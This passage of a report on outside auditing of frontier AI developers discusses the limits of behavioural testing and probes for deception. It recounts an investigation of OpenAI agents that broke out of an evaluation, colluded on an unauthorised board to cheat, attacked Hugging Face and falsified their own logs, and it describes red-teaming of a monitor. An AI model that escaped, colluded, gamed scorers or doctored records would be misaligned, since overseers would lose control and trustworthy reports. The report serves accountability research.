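Any developer large enough to need a framework under the state laws could afford $1 million, so money should not be the main obstacle. Finding qualified auditors and protecting trade secrets would be harder.

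An audit can also go out of date within weeks. Under one proposal, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and monitor the product automatically. A finding would lapse when one of its main assumptions stopped being true.

Brundage and colleagues want a body similar to the PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms in the United States, to check the auditors. They also propose that, from level 3, someone other than the developer pay for the audit. Not all of the paper's 48 authors endorse every claim. They include Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about private verifiers, and people from organisations that test or insure AI. Some of these organisations would gain work if audits became common.

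### What tests of behaviour cannot show

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even an evaluator who can run any test of a model's behaviour cannot establish that the model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always pass the test, a pass leaves the chance at 5%. If it would give itself away 40% of the time, and a model without a hidden objective always passes, the chance after a pass is

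(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 3%.

A pass is therefore some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, if concealment sometimes fails. To judge how strong that evidence is, evaluators need to know how often concealment fails, which they can't learn from models that were never caught. They could estimate the rate by planting hidden objectives in test models and counting how many they find, though a model that developed its own objective might hide it better.

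Several kinds of claim remain sound despite the objection. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, the test shows that it can write one. Seth and Sankarapu also accept tests of bias and of how reliably a model performs under specified conditions. A claim that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe is much weaker, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have underperformed on purpose. The objection largely doesn't affect claims about the developer's conduct, because records and repeat tests can still show whether the developer ran the test it reported, whether it tested the model it released, and whether it published the real scores.

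Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other documents on AI, and examined seven closely. Each of the seven includes at least one claim that independent evaluators could not check with the access they normally get. They rate California's SB 53 worse than the EU's AI Act because they think checking its claims about catastrophic risk requires access to the model's internals, which evaluators rarely have. They acknowledge that the ratings depend on how one reads each law. A developer can comply with SB 53 without proving that its model has no hidden objective, since the law mainly requires it to publish and follow a framework. The public may therefore mistake compliance for proof that the model is safe.

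They also want evaluators to examine the model's internal activity. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns which patterns of activity accompany a deceptive answer. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If 100 out of a million answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch almost all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, which someone would have to sort through.

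Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. They propose adding these methods to the access companies already grant voluntarily, and limiting the weight laws give to behavioural tests. Brundage and colleagues would also have level 2 auditors examine a model's internals to investigate whether it was deliberately underperforming, so the two proposals are closer than the May paper's title suggests.

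### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outside evaluators were able to study a real failure after OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The terms below come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

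| | |
|---|---|
| Team | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Time at OpenAI | Six days in three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI gave free use of its models worth about $400,000 |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Scope | Seven questions agreed in advance, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
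| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on their tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Many also studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the team found were small and easy to spot.

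The later visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted that these were incomplete, OpenAI shared a broader set of almost 1,200, which included some of the originals. The team checked its coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Evaluators can use this sort of check whenever a company chooses the documents, as long as they have a second set of records to compare them with.

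### An AI model as the investigators' assistant

Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was involved in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the team's Redwood member, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The model produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis that contained serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another time it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The team did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

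Using one of a developer's models to help investigate another is clearly risky, although the team said it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Future investigators could ask another company's model to repeat a random sample of the analysis. They might need the developer's permission, because they would be sending its confidential records to a competitor's model.

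The $400,000 of computing alone was within Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an entire level 1 audit. Without free credits, an evaluator would have needed a large budget just to read the evidence.

### What METR could not check

The agreement excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned corrections worked. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. These topics matter more than the details of the attack to anyone deciding whether OpenAI can safely continue.

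The team could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Shutting down a dangerous model is reasonable, but the shutdown prevented the team from testing whether the model would do the same again or go further. The team also could not rule out that agents had altered some records.

OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day as METR's report. METR's team had not seen that account beforehand and had no mandate to check it, so the shared date did not mean that either report confirmed the other.

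METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report disclosed. But OpenAI limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. To its credit, METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction choices. It stood by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how a team with a legal right to investigate would have written the report.

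Commenters on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the report should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. One of them still praised the team's work. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first data was insufficient.

### Three promises of outside scrutiny

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

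On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows for these measures to become law later.

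| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | Apparently each company |
| Who pays | Evaluators may not take funding from Anthropic | No terms reported | No rule reported |
| Who controls publication | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI redacted some of METR's findings | No rule reported |
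| What follows a bad finding | METR can publish it; no duty to correct it reported | No duty to correct it reported | The board committee must see that the company corrects it |

The Accord has the strongest remedies on paper, but the committee belongs to the company, and nobody outside can enforce the promise. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Two companies could therefore both report successful audits after very different examinations.

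Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would probably gain customers if the government required accreditation. Her question is still fair, and American accounting needed an answer to it after Enron.

### What Anthropic lets METR see

In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

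These terms came after difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose any limits on access.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

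Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators are not allowed to hold its shares or receive funding from it. METR, one of those evaluators, can afford to work without Anthropic's money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The restriction removes an auditor's usual reason to please its client. But METR still needs access, and a company that disliked its findings could invite another evaluator next time.

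METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture, or design, of Anthropic's models. The last exclusion may be the most important. Evaluators often find misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, as METR did at OpenAI. A new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Evaluators who know nothing about the architecture might not know how much of the reasoning they are missing.

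UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks have whole teams of inspectors, whose members rotate, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomes the agreement in the same article as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both men's companies might benefit from greater demand for outside testing. Krell is probably right that six people are too few to audit a whole laboratory, but they can still examine a few important claims thoroughly.

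### What evaluators have done since

METR says it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. One covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the other covered the automation of AI research.

According to METR, for an earlier review of this kind in 2025, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and a critique by Anthropic's staff, answered questions in writing and let METR interview important employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Brundage and colleagues count the 2025 review among the first level 1 audits. Employee-level access could support an audit closer to level 2 or 3, but only if METR uses it to check the company's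 statements against original records.

One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's agents for misbehaviour. METR reported on 22 October that they found several new weaknesses. It had also found weaknesses in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Much of Seth and Sankarapu's objection does not apply to these tests, because the evaluators create the misbehaviour themselves and know what the monitoring system should detect.

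OpenAI called the exercise a pilot for embedding evaluators, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some secrecy is justified, since a full list of weaknesses could help an agent or an attacker avoid detection. But OpenAI could show a government office the complete findings without publishing them.

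The Accord has moved more slowly. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by early December, task force officials had met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor. The deadline suggests that at least some companies had not yet appointed an auditor about two months after signing. The president's Super Intelligence Force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027.

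### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added, "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. The researchers believe that OpenAI really dismissed them for speaking out about safety, and they feared that it would use the case to cut its ties with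 METR.

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had not dismissed the three safety researchers for raising safety concerns, and that they had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The Journal reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company says it remains committed to outside evaluators, and it announced the METR and Redwood pilot later that month.

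The public evidence does not show who is right. Companies have good reasons to protect model designs, and the researchers may have broken a legitimate rule. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now be afraid to answer an evaluator's questions. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said this was already happening.

Companies could make staff less afraid to talk to evaluators by putting in writing what they may share. Anthropic has partly done this by encouraging employees to share information with METR, except in certain excluded categories. Private interviews, which METR has asked for, would also help, because without them a manager would know who had talked, and an employee could lose their job over an honest answer.

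### The power to require a remedy

Critics of voluntary testing, including Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, say that outside evaluations change little unless someone can make a company act on them. In the deterrence condition, p × d × L > G, embedded evaluators raise the chance of a check (p) and the chance that it finds a lapse (d). They raise the penalty (L), which is mostly bad publicity, much less.

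Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's monitoring system misses a third of the dangerous actions taken by an internal model. At Anthropic, METR could publish the finding, but the company could keep using the model. Under the Accord, a board committee would be responsible for getting the problem fixed, but the government could not enforce that commitment if the committee did nothing. California could fine the developer if it had broken its own framework. The EU could demand changes once the model was on the market, but an internal model might never be released.

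Publicity can sometimes be enough, and a company that invites evaluators probably wants to correct at least some of what they find. Cases are harder when a correction would delay an important model or cost a lot of money. Evaluators then need a way to send unredacted findings to an official who can order the company to stop. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contains parts of such a system, since its licensed verifiers would report to the government and the developer at the same time.

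Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations do most audits, because governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with the technology. Governments would accredit the auditors and enforce the consequences of the audits.

One of the forum commenters wants the law to require outside investigations after serious incidents, with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American aircraft accidents. The law could also require developers to preserve the model and its records so that investigators could test the model under secure conditions, which METR was unable to do at OpenAI.
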